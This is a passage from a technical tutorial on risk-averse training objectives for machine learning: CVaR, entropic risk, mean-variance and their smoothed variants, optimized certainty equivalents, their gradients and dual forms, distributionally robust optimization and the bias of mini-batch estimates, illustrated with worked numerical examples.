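Li and colleagues describe the approximation as the mean plus γ times the variance, which leaves out the factor of one half. On Model A at γ = 0.1, the exact value is 0.680, the formula with γ/2 gives 0.672, and the formula with γ gives 0.744. At γ = 1, even the formula with γ/2 is far too low, giving 1.32 when the exact value is 2.05. This is because it has no terms beyond the variance, and A's losses are strongly skewed, with a rare value far above the rest.

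At the other end, both CVaR and entropic risk approach the largest loss. CVaR reaches it once α is no larger than the proportion of examples with that loss, which is 0.1 for Model A, and reducing α further has no effect. Entropic risk gets closer as γ increases but always stays below it. If the largest loss M occurs with probability p, the entropic risk is at least M − log(1/p)/γ, which for Model A at γ = 10 is 4.2 − 0.23 = 3.97. Mean-variance passes the largest loss at c = 2.5 and keeps growing as c increases, because of the fault described below.

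### CVaR and entropic risk on the same tail

CVaR and entropic risk differ in which examples count and how much each one counts, although they give similar values on Model A with α = 0.2 and γ = 1.

Changing a loss below the threshold has no effect on CVaR unless the loss crosses the threshold. Suppose Model A's loss on its easy examples rose from 0.2 to 4.0. Its mean loss would rise from 0.6 to 4.02, but its CVaR at α = 0.1 would remain 4.2 because the worst tenth would be unchanged. Its entropic risk at γ = 1 would rise from 2.05 to 4.02. Entropic risk uses every example, since exp(γt) is positive everywhere, although examples far below the threshold have very little influence.

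CVaR also does not measure how the losses are spread *within* the tail. A Model C with a loss of 0.2 on 80% of examples and 2.3 on the other 20% would have a mean loss of 0.62, close to A's.

| | Model A | Model C | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 2.20 | 2.30 | A |
| Entropic risk, γ = 1 | 2.05 | 1.09 | C |

A's worst fifth mixes losses of 4.2 and 0.2, while C's worst fifth is 2.3 throughout. CVaR compares only the averages, so it ranks A slightly ahead. Entropic risk ranks A far behind because of the 4.2s. Since the two objectives can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, no general rule converts α into γ. A developer who cares about the total harm in the worst fifth should prefer CVaR's ranking, and one who thinks a loss of 4.2 is much more than twice as bad as a loss of 2.3 should prefer entropic risk's.

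The gap is much larger for very rare losses. Suppose a model has a loss of 20 on one example in a million and zero on all others. Its mean loss is 0.00002, and its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.0001, five times as much. Its entropic risk at γ = 1 is 6.19, because exp(20) is about 485 million, which more than offsets the one-in-a-million probability. At γ = 0.5, the entropic risk falls to 0.04. CVaR grows linearly with the size of a tail loss and changes gradually with α. Under the exponential transform, a modest change in γ can determine whether a rare failure dominates the objective or barely affects it.

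Entropic risk doesn't grow exponentially with the losses, because the logarithm undoes the exponential. If no example's loss rises by more than 1, the entropic risk rises by at most 1. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for training. If a small change in the model's parameters changes each loss by at most a fixed multiple of the size of that change, the same bound holds for the tilted loss at every γ. The exponential controls how much weight the objective gives each example.

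One argument for entropic risk is that its transform is smooth. The slope of the CVaR transform jumps from 0 to 1/α at the threshold, so with α = 0.05, an example that crosses the threshold goes from having no weight to having twenty times its weight in the mean. Asness, Keith and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk*, list this kink as one of two main obstacles to minimising CVaR, because standard methods for functions with kinks converge slowly. The other is that examples below the threshold take computation but contribute nothing to the objective or its gradient.

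The exponential transform has no kink, but this advantage shrinks as γ grows. For losses that are smooth and strongly convex in the parameters, Li and colleagues show that the tilted loss is smooth at every finite γ, but its maximum curvature eventually grows in proportion to γ, so gradient descent needs smaller steps. When γ is very large, the tilted loss approximates the largest loss, which has kinks, and optimizing it involves much of the same difficulty.

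CVaR handles a change in the loss's units better than entropic risk does, because it scales with the losses and α still means the same fraction of examples. Doubling all of Model A's losses doubles its CVaR from 2.2 to 4.4, but raises its entropic risk at γ = 1 from 2.05 to 6.10. The developer would have to halve γ to preserve the original emphasis. Units can differ even on the same task, because some programs compute a classifier's log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label) with natural logarithms and others use base 2. Losses in base 2 are about 1.44 times as large, so γ = 1 with natural logarithms corresponds to γ of about 0.69 in base 2.

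*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where the choice between a tail average and an exponential average changes how large a model has to be. The paper studies a d × d matrix that stores n associations between keys and targets and gives every target a score for each key. Standard classification training compares the correct target's score with the log-sum-exp of the competing scores. Apart from a constant, this log-sum-exp is the entropic risk of the competing scores with γ = 1. It stays within about log n of the largest competing score, so it reflects the requirement that the correct target score higher than every other target. In the paper's random model, meeting that requirement for all keys takes a d² of at least about 2n log n.

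Barnfield and colleagues then replaced the log-sum-exp with the CVaR of the competitors' scores, which is the average over a fixed top fraction of them. This average remains comparable to a typical competitor's score, and a matrix with d² proportional to n is enough to satisfy the new criterion for nearly all keys. A smaller matrix suffices because the criterion is weaker. Beating the tail average guarantees only that the correct target ranks somewhere in the top fraction.

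### The bound that connects them

Although the two objectives can disagree, entropic risk does give an upper bound on CVaR. The proof needs one inequality: x ≤ exp(x − 1) for every x, with equality at x = 1. Setting x = γt gives

$$\max(t, 0) \le \frac{1}{\gamma}\,e^{\gamma t - 1}.$$

Replacing the left side with the right side in the CVaR formula can only raise the total. Minimising the new total over λ, by the same steps as for entropic risk, gives

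$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L) \le \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}] + \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Model A's entropic risk at γ = 1 is 2.05, so its worst fifth averages at most 2.05 + log 5 = 3.66. This bound is loose, since the true average is 2.2, but it holds for any distribution with that entropic risk.

The inequality holds for every positive γ, and the smallest value of the right side is the *entropic value at risk* (EVaR), which Ahmadi-Javid proposed in 2012 as a bound on CVaR that can take less computation. For Model A at α = 0.2, the best γ is about 1.01, and the EVaR is again 3.66 to two decimals. In increasing order, the 80% quantile is 0.2, CVaR is 2.2, EVaR is 3.66 and the largest loss is 4.2. The order is the same for every loss distribution, though two neighbours may be equal.

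EVaR does not have entropic risk's problem with units, because the search over γ adapts to the scale of the losses. If every loss doubles, the best γ halves and EVaR doubles. Li and colleagues also show that a model that minimises EVaR also minimises the tilted loss for some γ, which α determines implicitly. A developer who finds it easier to choose a fraction of examples than a tilt can therefore set α and let the optimisation find γ. Li and colleagues also construct a tilted value at risk, which lies between the quantile and EVaR and so approximates the quantile more closely than EVaR does. It may be above or below CVaR, and it is not coherent.

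### Mean-variance and its repair

The full quadratic can penalise unusually *low* losses, as the earlier example of a loss of 0 or 4 showed. For general c, its slope is 1 + 2ct, which is negative when t is below −1/(2c).

Reversing the proportions in Model A gives a model with a loss of 4 on nine examples in ten and 0 on the tenth. Its mean loss is 3.6 and its variance is again 1.44, so mean-variance with c = 0.5 gives 4.32. On the model's best examples, the remainder is 0 − 3.6 = −3.6. The transform's slope there is −2.6, so training would lower the objective by making the model worse on the examples it handles perfectly.

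For this reason, Holland objects to calling mean-variance an OCE, and says the description fails when losses are unbounded above and below. The problem can also occur with bounded losses, as it does in the reversed model, whose losses lie between 0 and 4. Mean-variance agrees with a genuine OCE if no loss is more than 1/(2c) below the mean, because every remainder then lies on the rising part of the curve. Model A's easy losses are 0.4 below its mean, so it meets this condition for c up to 1.25. If all losses lie in a range of width R, any c ≤ 1/(2R) is safe.

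*Monotone mean-variance* uses the truncated quadratic, which for a general c is

$$\varphi(t) = \frac{\max(1+2ct,\,0)^2 - 1}{4c}.$$

This transform equals t + ct² to the right of −1/(2c) and stays at −1/(4c) to the left. *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* uses the case c = 0.5. The best threshold is still the mean when no loss is more than 1/(2c) below it. Otherwise, it is the λ for which the average of max(1 + 2c(L − λ), 0) equals 1. For the reversed model, this gives λ = 3.89 and a value of 3.94 instead of 4.32. For Model A at c = 3, making the transform constant on the left reduces the value from 4.92 to 3.45. As c grows further, the value approaches 4.2 without exceeding it.

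Some applications may call for penalising both unusually high and unusually low losses. Holland argues that objectives such as CVaR and entropic risk respond strongly to the high ones and tend to neglect the low ones, and that losses can have long tails in both directions during training, particularly when they have no lower bound. His threshold risks deliberately penalise deviations in both directions. But such an objective can give a better score to a model that is worse on every example. It therefore suits someone who values predictable losses for their own sake, and is a poor substitute for an objective that reduces the upper tail.

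### Smoothing the kink in CVaR

A common way to remove CVaR's kink is to replace max(t, 0) with the *softplus* function, τ log(1 + exp(t/τ)). This curve is close to zero for very negative t, close to t for large t, and bends gradually in between. The parameter τ sets the width of the bend.

*Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* includes a transform of this kind, called Smooth-CVaR, with the printed formula

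$$u(x) = \alpha \log\bigl(1 + e^{x/\alpha}\bigr).$$

Here α takes the place of τ, and the factor 1/α that should multiply the whole expression is missing. The slope is exp(x/α)/(1 + exp(x/α)), which is below 1 for every x. The total λ + E[u(L − λ)] therefore falls whenever λ falls, so no best threshold exists. For Model A with α = 0.2, the total is 0.725 at λ = 0.2, 0.656 at λ = 0 and 0.6004 at λ = −1, and it approaches the mean, 0.6, as λ decreases further. The printed Smooth-CVaR violates the paper's assumption that 1 lies strictly inside the range of slopes, although the paper states that all seven of its example transforms satisfy it.

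This makes the results reported for Smooth-CVaR hard to interpret. If the program used the printed formula with an accurate search for λ, it minimised the expected loss. In one comparison of stock portfolios, the Smooth-CVaR portfolio had an annual return of 21.4% and a CVaR of 0.0348, against 12.6% and 0.0239 for the portfolio optimised for ordinary CVaR. An objective close to the mean would produce this combination of a higher return and a much worse tail, but we can't tell from these figures which formula the program used.

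Restoring the factor and giving the smoothing its own parameter yields

$$\varphi(t) = \frac{\tau}{\alpha}\log\bigl(1 + e^{t/\tau}\bigr),$$

whose slope runs from 0 to 1/α and so passes through 1 whenever α is below 1. Barnfield and colleagues smooth their tail average in this way. *Adaptive sampling strategies for risk-averse stochastic optimization with constraints* (2020) gives a bound on the error: the smoothed value differs from CVaR by at most τ log 2/α. The bound follows from the fact that softplus exceeds max(t, 0) by at most τ log 2, with the largest gap at t = 0. For α = 0.2 and τ = 0.1 it is 0.35. A smaller α needs a smaller τ for the same accuracy, which makes the bend sharper again. Asness and colleagues complain that conventional smoothing gives no clear rule for this choice, and their method adapts the smoothing as the optimisation proceeds.

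The scaled transform still isn't zero at t = 0 and doesn't have slope 1 there, so it adds the same constant to every model's value. Shifting the curve removes the constant and leaves a tidier expression:

$$\varphi(t) = \frac{\tau}{\alpha}\log\bigl(1-\alpha+\alpha e^{t/\tau}\bigr).$$

Three of the four standard transforms are limits of this formula. As τ goes to 0, it becomes max(t, 0)/α, the CVaR transform. As α goes to 0 with τ fixed, it becomes τ(exp(t/τ) − 1), the entropic transform with γ = 1/τ. As α goes to 1, it becomes t. *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (Gladin, Kroshnin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same family, up to constants, and points out that CVaR and log-sum-exp are limiting cases.

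Gladin and colleagues started from entropic risk. Its exponential transform has no limit on its slope, so a single large loss can cause numerical overflow. Their softplus version caps the slope at 1/α, as in CVaR, and remains smooth. The normalised transform is never above the CVaR transform with the same α or the entropic transform with γ = 1/τ, so its OCE never exceeds the corresponding CVaR or entropic risk. For Model A with α = 0.2, it gives 2.11 when τ = 0.1, close to the CVaR of 2.2. When τ = 1, it gives 1.33, well below both the CVaR and the entropic risk of 2.05. A large τ therefore weakens the emphasis on the tail as well as smoothing the kink in the CVaR transform.

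### Letting the rest of the distribution count

Smoothing gives examples just below the threshold some influence, but examples far below it still have almost none. "Leaky" versions of CVaR keep a small slope there. The simplest mixes CVaR with the mean. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) uses such a mixture, with weight 1 − ε on CVaR and ε on the mean loss, and smooths the kink as well. Without the smoothing, the mixture is an OCE with

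$$\varphi(t) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\alpha}\max(t,0) + \varepsilon t.$$

A weighted average of the mean and CVaR is itself an OCE, because every threshold is equally good for the mean and the average can therefore use CVaR's best threshold. Averaging two OCEs doesn't usually produce another one, since each has its own best threshold. With weight ε on the mean, the transform has slope ε below the threshold and ε + (1 − ε)/α above it.

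Lee and colleagues describe the same two-slope transform as a softer way of selecting examples in their discussion of the inverted OCE. The earlier example with losses of 0, 40, 80 and 120 also used this transform, with slopes of 1/2 and 2, which correspond to ε = 1/2 and α = 1/3. The mean of the four losses is 60 and the average of the worst third is 110. The OCE in that example, 85, is halfway between them.

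With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, Model A scores 0.9 × 4.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 3.84. The worsened version, with a loss of 4.0 on its easy examples, scores 4.18. Ordinary CVaR at α = 0.1 gave both 4.2, so the small weight on the mean is enough to rank Model A as better. Like CVaR's, the mixture's transform consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink, so the mixture keeps CVaR's proportional scaling.

The Leaky-CVaR in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* instead uses a curve below the threshold, −arctan(−t/α) for negative t, with the usual t/α above. Its slope is continuous and fades towards zero far below the threshold, so the easiest examples count for little. Because the slope at t = 0 is 1/α rather than 1, the printed formula is off by a constant, about −0.71 for α = 0.2. It gives 1.37 for Model A and −0.01 for Model B, whose loss is always 0.7. Adding 0.71 to both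 gives 2.08 and 0.70. Unlike the missing factor in Smooth-CVaR, this constant doesn't affect which model comes out best.

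## How the objective reweights examples

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly computes the objective's gradient, which is the list of how fast the objective rises with each of the model's parameters, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. The gradient of the expected loss is the plain average of the gradients of the individual losses. An OCE's gradient is a weighted average of them, with larger weights on examples where the model does badly.

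### The gradient of an OCE

Write L(θ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ. The OCE is the total λ + E[φ(L(θ) − λ)] at the best threshold λ*. A change in θ affects this total directly, through the losses, and indirectly, because λ* moves too. The chain rule gives one term for each effect:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{OCE} = \bigl(1-\mathbb{E}[\phi'(L-\lambda^*)]\bigr)\nabla\lambda^* + \mathbb{E}[\phi'(L-\lambda^*)\,\nabla L].$$

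The expression in the large brackets is the slope of the total in λ, which is zero at the best threshold. The indirect effect therefore drops out:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{OCE} = \mathbb{E}[\phi'(L-\lambda^*)\,\nabla L].$$

The threshold's movement has little effect on the OCE, as Model A shows. Under mean-variance with c = 0.5, its OCE is 1.32 and λ* is 0.6. If the loss on its hard examples falls from 4.2 to 4.1, λ* moves to 0.59 and the OCE becomes 1.27445, compared with 1.27450 if λ stayed at 0.6.

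*Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* proves the gradient formula for twice-differentiable transforms, although a more careful argument needs only a continuous first derivative. When several thresholds λ are optimal, they all give the same weights, because raising λ from one to another cannot raise any example's weight, and no weight can fall if the average stays at 1.

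### The weights on Model A

An example with loss L gets weight q = φ'(L − λ*). The weights are never negative, because φ is nondecreasing, and they average 1, because this condition defines λ*. Since φ is convex, its slope never decreases, so an example with a higher loss never gets a smaller weight than one with a lower loss.

| Objective | Weight, loss 4.2 | Weight, loss 0.2 | Hard examples' share of the weight |
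|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 5 | 0.56 | 50% |
| Entropic risk, γ = 1 | 8.6 | 0.16 | 86% |
| Mean-variance, c = 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.6 | 46% |

Suppose a small change to the model would lower the loss by 0.05 on every hard example and raise it by 0.01 on every easy one. The expected loss would rise by 0.004, so training with ERM would not make the change. CVaR would fall by about 0.020, entropic risk by 0.041 and mean-variance by 0.017, so training on any of these would make it.

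The weights must average 1, so examples that make up a fraction p of the data can have an average weight of at most 1/p. Model A's hard examples make up a tenth of the data, so their average weight can be at most 10. If they made up half of the data, with the same loss of 4.2, their weight under entropic risk would be 1.96 instead of 8.6. Rare examples can therefore have large weights, but a rare example with a low loss still gets a weight below 1.

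The weights change as training proceeds. If the loss on Model A's hard examples fell to 2.2, their weight would drop to 4.5 under entropic risk and 2.8 under mean-variance. Under CVaR it would stay at 5, because those examples would still be in the worst fifth.

This movement gives an OCE curvature even where the individual losses are linear. Suppose two equally common examples have losses θ and −θ. Each loss has a constant slope, but their entropic risk is about γθ²/2 for small θ, so its slope changes at a rate of about γ. This contradicts a lemma in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* that the OCE's gradient changes no faster than those of the individual losses. The error matters for choosing a step size.

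### Ties at the threshold

The CVaR transform has a kink at zero, so the formula does not determine the weight of an example whose loss equals λ*. The gradient theorem in *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* excludes plain CVaR because it is not smooth, although the paper's experiments apply the algorithm to CVaR.

When all the losses in a sample are different, at most one example lies at the threshold, and its weight is whatever makes the weights average 1. With ten examples and α = 0.25, the two largest losses each get a weight of 4, the third-largest gets 2, and the rest get 0.

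Model A's weights are harder to determine because, with α = 0.2, nine in ten examples lie exactly at the threshold of 0.2. The weights must average 1, but the average is 0.5 if all these easy examples get the left-hand slope of 0, and 5 if they all get the right-hand slope of 5. The hard examples contribute 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the average, so the easy ones must contribute the other 0.5. Giving each easy example a weight of about 0.56 achieves this, but giving one in nine a weight of 5 and the rest 0 also works.

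Neither choice gives a true gradient, because CVaR has none here. If a step raises the loss by 0.01 on half of the easy examples and lowers it by 0.01 on the other half, the worst fifth will consist of the hard examples and some of the easy ones that got worse, so CVaR rises by 0.005. The opposite step also raises it by 0.005, so no single slope can describe the change in both directions. In a real dataset, slight differences among the easy losses would determine which ninth of the easy examples got the weight of 5.

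### The OCE as a worst case

The same weights also give the mix of examples that maximizes the mean loss minus a penalty, which grows as the mix moves further from the original.

Let P be the distribution of the data and Q a reweighting of it, under which each example is q times as common as under P. The weights q are nonnegative and average 1 under P, and the mean loss under Q is E[qL]. The penalty comes from the *convex conjugate* of φ,

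$$\phi^*(q) = \sup_t\,\{qt-\phi(t)\},$$

which is the greatest height of the line qt above the curve φ. It follows that φ(t) ≥ qt − φ*(q) for every t, with equality when q is the slope of φ at t. Setting t = L − λ, averaging and adding λ gives

$$\lambda+\mathbb{E}[\phi(L-\lambda)] \;\ge\; \lambda+\mathbb{E}[q(L-\lambda)]-\mathbb{E}[\phi^*(q)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[qL]-\mathbb{E}[\phi^*(q)].$$

On the right, λ cancels because q averages 1. So the total at any threshold is at least as large as the penalised mean under any reweighting. With λ = λ* and q = φ'(L − λ*), the two sides are equal. Therefore

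$$\mathrm{OCE}_\phi(L) = \max_{Q}\,\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_Q[L]-\mathbb{E}[\phi^*(q)]\bigr\},$$

and the gradient weights are a reweighting that attains the maximum. This is the *dual form* of the OCE. Ben-Tal and Teboulle used it in 2007 to connect the OCE with divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another. (Many papers write φ for the penalty function and φ* for the transform, the reverse of the notation here.)

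The penalty is zero when Q = P and never negative, because φ(0) = 0 and φ(t) ≥ t. Since φ is nondecreasing, φ*(q) is infinite for negative q, which rules out negative weights.

| Objective | φ*(q) | Penalty on Q |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 0 for q from 0 to 1/α, infinite otherwise | none if every weight is at most 1/α |
| Entropic risk | (q log q − q + 1)/γ | relative entropy, E[q log q], divided by γ |
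| Monotone mean-variance | (q − 1)²/(4c) for q ≥ 0 | chi-square divergence, E[(q − 1)²], divided by 4c |

This numerical check uses mean-variance with c = 0.5 and varies the proportion of hard examples in Model A's data. The full and monotone versions of mean-variance agree on this model.

| Hard examples under Q | Mean loss under Q | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
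| 30% | 1.40 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| 46% | 2.04 | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| 60% | 2.60 | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| 100% | 4.20 | 4.50 | −0.30 |

The maximum is 1.32, reached when hard examples have 46% of the total weight. These values match the OCE and the weight of 4.6. Under entropic risk with γ = 1, the worst reweighting gives hard examples 86% of the total weight. The mean loss is then 3.63, and subtracting the penalty of 1.58 leaves 2.05.

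A mixture of CVaR and the mean bounds the weights from below as well as above. In the earlier example with losses of 0, 40, 80 and 120, the transform had slopes of 1/2 and 2, so every weight must lie between those values. The weights that give the largest weighted mean loss are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2, and that mean is 85, the same as the OCE. The loss of 80 lies at the threshold, and its weight is 1 because the weights must average 1.

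The full quadratic allows negative weights, such as the −2.6 on the reversed Model A's best examples. The monotone version gives those examples a weight of 0 and the others 1.11. Papers on divergences do not always distinguish the two versions. *General risk measures for robust machine learning* (2019) pairs the chi-square penalty (q − 1)² with the transform t + t²/4, which is correct only for t ≥ −2 if the weights must be nonnegative. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) uses a squared positive part instead, and its formula is monotone mean-variance with the threshold shifted by a constant.

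An OCE is lower than the mean loss under its worst-case reweighting whenever the penalty is positive. For Model A under mean-variance, reweighting raises the mean by 1.44, and the penalty subtracts half of that increase. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that when the penalty is strong enough to keep Q close to P, the worst-case mean exceeds the mean under P by an amount proportional to the variance of the losses, for any smooth divergence. For entropic risk, this amount is about γ times the variance, twice as much as the entropic risk itself exceeds the mean under P. Li and colleagues' approximation for entropic risk uses γ where it should use γ/2, so it describes the worst-case mean instead.

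### Penalties and fixed balls

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to minimise its worst expected loss over a set of distributions. This set is often a *ball*, which contains every distribution Q whose divergence from P is at most some radius r. DRO applies no penalty to distributions within the ball and excludes all others. The dual form of an OCE instead has a penalty that usually grows as Q moves further from P.

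A penalty on relative entropy is easy to confuse with a bound on it. *Risk-Entropic Flow Matching* (Ramezani and Englard, 2025) states the dual form of entropic risk correctly, then describes it as the worst expected loss over all reweightings with bounded relative entropy. No single bound gives the same reweighting as the penalty for every model. At γ = 1, the worst reweighting for Model A has a relative entropy of 1.58. For Model B, whose loss never varies, the maximum is at Q = P, where the relative entropy is zero.

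The worst case over a ball requires one more minimisation. If Q has a relative entropy of at most r, the dual form implies that its mean loss is at most the entropic risk plus r/γ, for every γ. The best of these bounds is exact. Holland and Tanabe give the result for bounded losses:

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L] = \inf_{\gamma>0}\left\{\frac{r}{\gamma}+\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]\right\},$$

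where KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, another name for relative entropy. With r = log(1/α), this is the entropic value at risk, which for Model A at α = 0.2 was 3.66. For other divergences, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives a dual with two variables. One acts as the threshold and the other sets the strength of the penalty, which an OCE fixes in advance.

The best γ depends on the model. It is about 1.01 for Model A when r = log 5, but for Model B the expression keeps falling as γ grows. Holland and Tanabe conclude that minimising over the ball is not in general equivalent to minimising the tilted risk at any fixed γ. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that a model with the lowest entropic value at risk also minimises the tilted risk for some γ. If a model and a γ together give the lowest value, the model must be the best one at that γ. But the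 developer does not know this γ before solving the problem, and the two objectives can still rank other models differently.

With a chi-square ball, the difference is visible in the formula. Minimising the mean plus c times the variance plus r/(4c) over c gives

$$\mathbb{E}[L]+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}(L)},$$

provided that the weights stay nonnegative. The penalised form adds a multiple of the variance, and the ball adds a multiple of the standard deviation. For Model A with r = 1.44, the ball gives 0.6 + 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.04, which was the worst-case mean at 46% in the table. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) recounts a finding that ball-constrained DRO amounts to "variance regularization". For the chi-square ball, the added term is proportional to the square root of the variance.

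Doubling every loss doubles the worst mean over any fixed set of distributions, but it generally doubles an OCE only if the transform consists of two straight lines. Such transforms limit each example's weight separately, whereas a divergence ball limits an average over all the examples. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) makes a related point about the Cressie–Read divergences, a family that includes chi-square. The worst-case formula for these divergences has a threshold and a convex transform, as an OCE does, but it is not strictly an OCE because it raises the average to a power before adding the threshold.

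CVaR belongs to both classes. Its penalty is either zero or infinite, so it is the worst mean over a fixed set of weightings, defined by a cap on each weight instead of a radius. Föllmer and Weber note that every coherent risk measure has a penalty of this kind. For most other OCEs, the penalised and constrained problems differ, and an algorithm for the first may not solve the second. *Large-Scale Non-convex Stochastic Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives this as the limitation of an earlier general method.

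### Protection against distribution shift

Rearranging the dual form gives an upper limit on the mean loss after a shift from P to Q:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \le \mathrm{OCE}_\phi(L)+\mathbb{E}[\phi^*(q)].$$

If hard examples go from 10% to 30% of the cases Model A is used on, its mean loss rises to 1.4. Each hard example is then three times as common, which is within the cap of 5 for α = 0.2, so the CVaR of 2.2 is a valid upper bound on the mean loss. If hard examples go to 60%, each is six times as common, which is above the cap, and the mean loss of 2.6 exceeds the CVaR. Entropic risk still gives an upper bound for this larger shift, but the bound is higher, at 2.05 plus a relative entropy of 0.75, or 2.80.

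Restricting the data to one group is also a reweighting. If the group makes up a fraction p of the examples, Q gives its members a weight of 1/p and all other examples a weight of zero. CVaR is therefore an upper bound on the mean loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, even if group membership was not recorded. To cover a group that makes up 5% of the data, α must be 0.05 or less. The bound is conservative because it also covers every arbitrary collection of examples of that size.

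Holland and Tanabe extend this argument to balls, but their rule for choosing the radius can make it much larger than necessary. They set the radius to the value of the divergence function at the largest weight required for any group. For a group that makes up a tenth of the data, that weight is 10, and the chi-square function gives (10 − 1)² = 81. The group's actual divergence is only 9, because the other nine-tenths of the examples have a weight of zero and contribute very little.

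Reweighting can make examples more common, but it cannot add cases that never occur under P. If a hospital buys a scanner whose images look unlike any in the original population, the objective gives no information about the loss on those images for any α or γ. Training uses a sample in place of P, so a rare disease missing from the sample gets no weight, even if it occurs under P. Reweighting also cannot change the correct label for an input that appears in the sample with only one label, so old messages with their old labels give no protection if the rules for what counts as spam change.

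This restriction comes from the penalty. Every transform considered so far is finite at all t, so φ*(q) grows faster than any multiple of q and the penalty is infinite for any Q that includes new cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* also covers divergences that grow more slowly. Balls defined by these divergences can contain distributions with new cases, and the dual then includes a condition on the largest loss over every conceivable case. This protects against more, but many loss functions are unbounded above.

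*Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* gives another kind of limit, which applies even when the new losses are unlike the old ones. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the losses have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the weights have a variance of at most σ² under both distributions, the OCE changes by at most √(1 + σ²) times this distance. Model A's weights under mean-variance have a variance of 1.44, which gives a factor of 1.56. The distance depends on the losses after the shift, so a developer cannot measure it until the new cases arrive.

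Even among shifts that only reweight the examples, the worst one may be unlikely. It depends only on the losses, so it can combine blurry photographs, unusual patients and wrongly labelled examples in proportions that no real population would have. Preparing for a shift that never happens can raise the mean loss in use. Model B scored better than Model A on all three tail-sensitive objectives, but if B's loss stays at 0.7 in every mix, its mean loss is lower than A's only when hard examples make up more than 12.5% of the cases in use.

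## Training on mini-batches

In the gradient of an OCE, an example's weight depends on how far its loss is from the threshold λ*, which depends on the losses of all the other examples. Programs that train large models take each gradient step on a mini-batch, a small random set of examples, so they never compute all those losses at once. This works for the expected loss because a random batch's average gradient is correct on average at any batch size. For an OCE, the plug-in estimate treats the batch as if it were the whole distribution, with its own best threshold and weights, and on average it underestimates the OCE.

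### Why the batch value is too low

Let Ĝ(λ) be λ plus the average of φ(L − λ) over one batch. At any fixed λ, the average of Ĝ(λ) over all possible batches is G(λ). But the plug-in estimate picks a new λ for every batch, and a threshold fitted to one batch gives that batch a total no higher than λ* would. Averaging over batches gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_\lambda \widehat{G}(\lambda)\Bigr] \le \min_\lambda \mathbb{E}\bigl[\widehat{G}(\lambda)\bigr] = \mathrm{OCE}_\phi(L).$$

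Model A has a loss of 4.2 on a tenth of examples (the hard ones) and 0.2 on the rest, so its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 2.2. The CVaR of a batch of ten is the average of its two largest losses. This is 0.2 if the batch contains no hard examples (35% of batches), 2.2 if it contains exactly one (39%), and 4.2 if it contains two or more (26%). The mean over batches is 2.03, which is below the model's CVaR of 2.2.

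| Batch size | CVaR, α = 0.2 | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Entropic risk, γ = 1 | Mean-variance, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.26 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.03 | 2.81 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 3.73 | 2.02 | 1.31 |
| Whole distribution | 2.20 | 4.20 | 2.05 | 1.32 |

The mini-batch gradient is biased in the same way. At α = 0.2, hard examples should carry 50% of the weight, but in batches of ten they carry 46% on average.

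With a single example, the best threshold is that example's own loss, the remainder is zero and the OCE equals the loss. Every column therefore starts at the mean, 0.60, and training on an OCE one example at a time is equivalent to ERM for any φ. Splitting a larger batch across processors can accidentally increase the bias. If a program splits a batch of 32 across eight processors and each computes the OCE of its own four examples, the bias is that of a batch of four.

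In large batches, the two CVaR columns behave differently. At α = 0.2, a threshold of 0.2 is best for the whole distribution and for any batch with at most a fifth of hard examples, so fitting the threshold to each batch makes no difference for almost every large batch. At α = 0.1, the hard examples are exactly the worst tenth of the distribution. The best threshold for a batch of 100 is 0.2 if it has nine hard examples and 4.2 if it has eleven, and fitting the threshold to each batch lowers the average CVaR of such batches by 0.47. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves that, for losses between 0 and B, the CVaR shortfall in batches of n is at most a constant times B/√(αn). For the chi-square penalty, which belongs to monotone mean-variance, the shortfall shrinks faster, like 1/n. In the last column of the table, it is exactly 0.72/n.

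A value that is too low does harm only if it changes which model comes out best. Model B's loss is always 0.7, so its CVaR is 0.7 in any batch. Model A's expected CVaR at α = 0.2 is 0.96 even in batches of two, so B still comes out best. This may be why *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* found the error from the bias negligible even in batches of ten, in experiments on handwritten and typed digits and on ImageNet photographs.

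### The batch average as a risk measure

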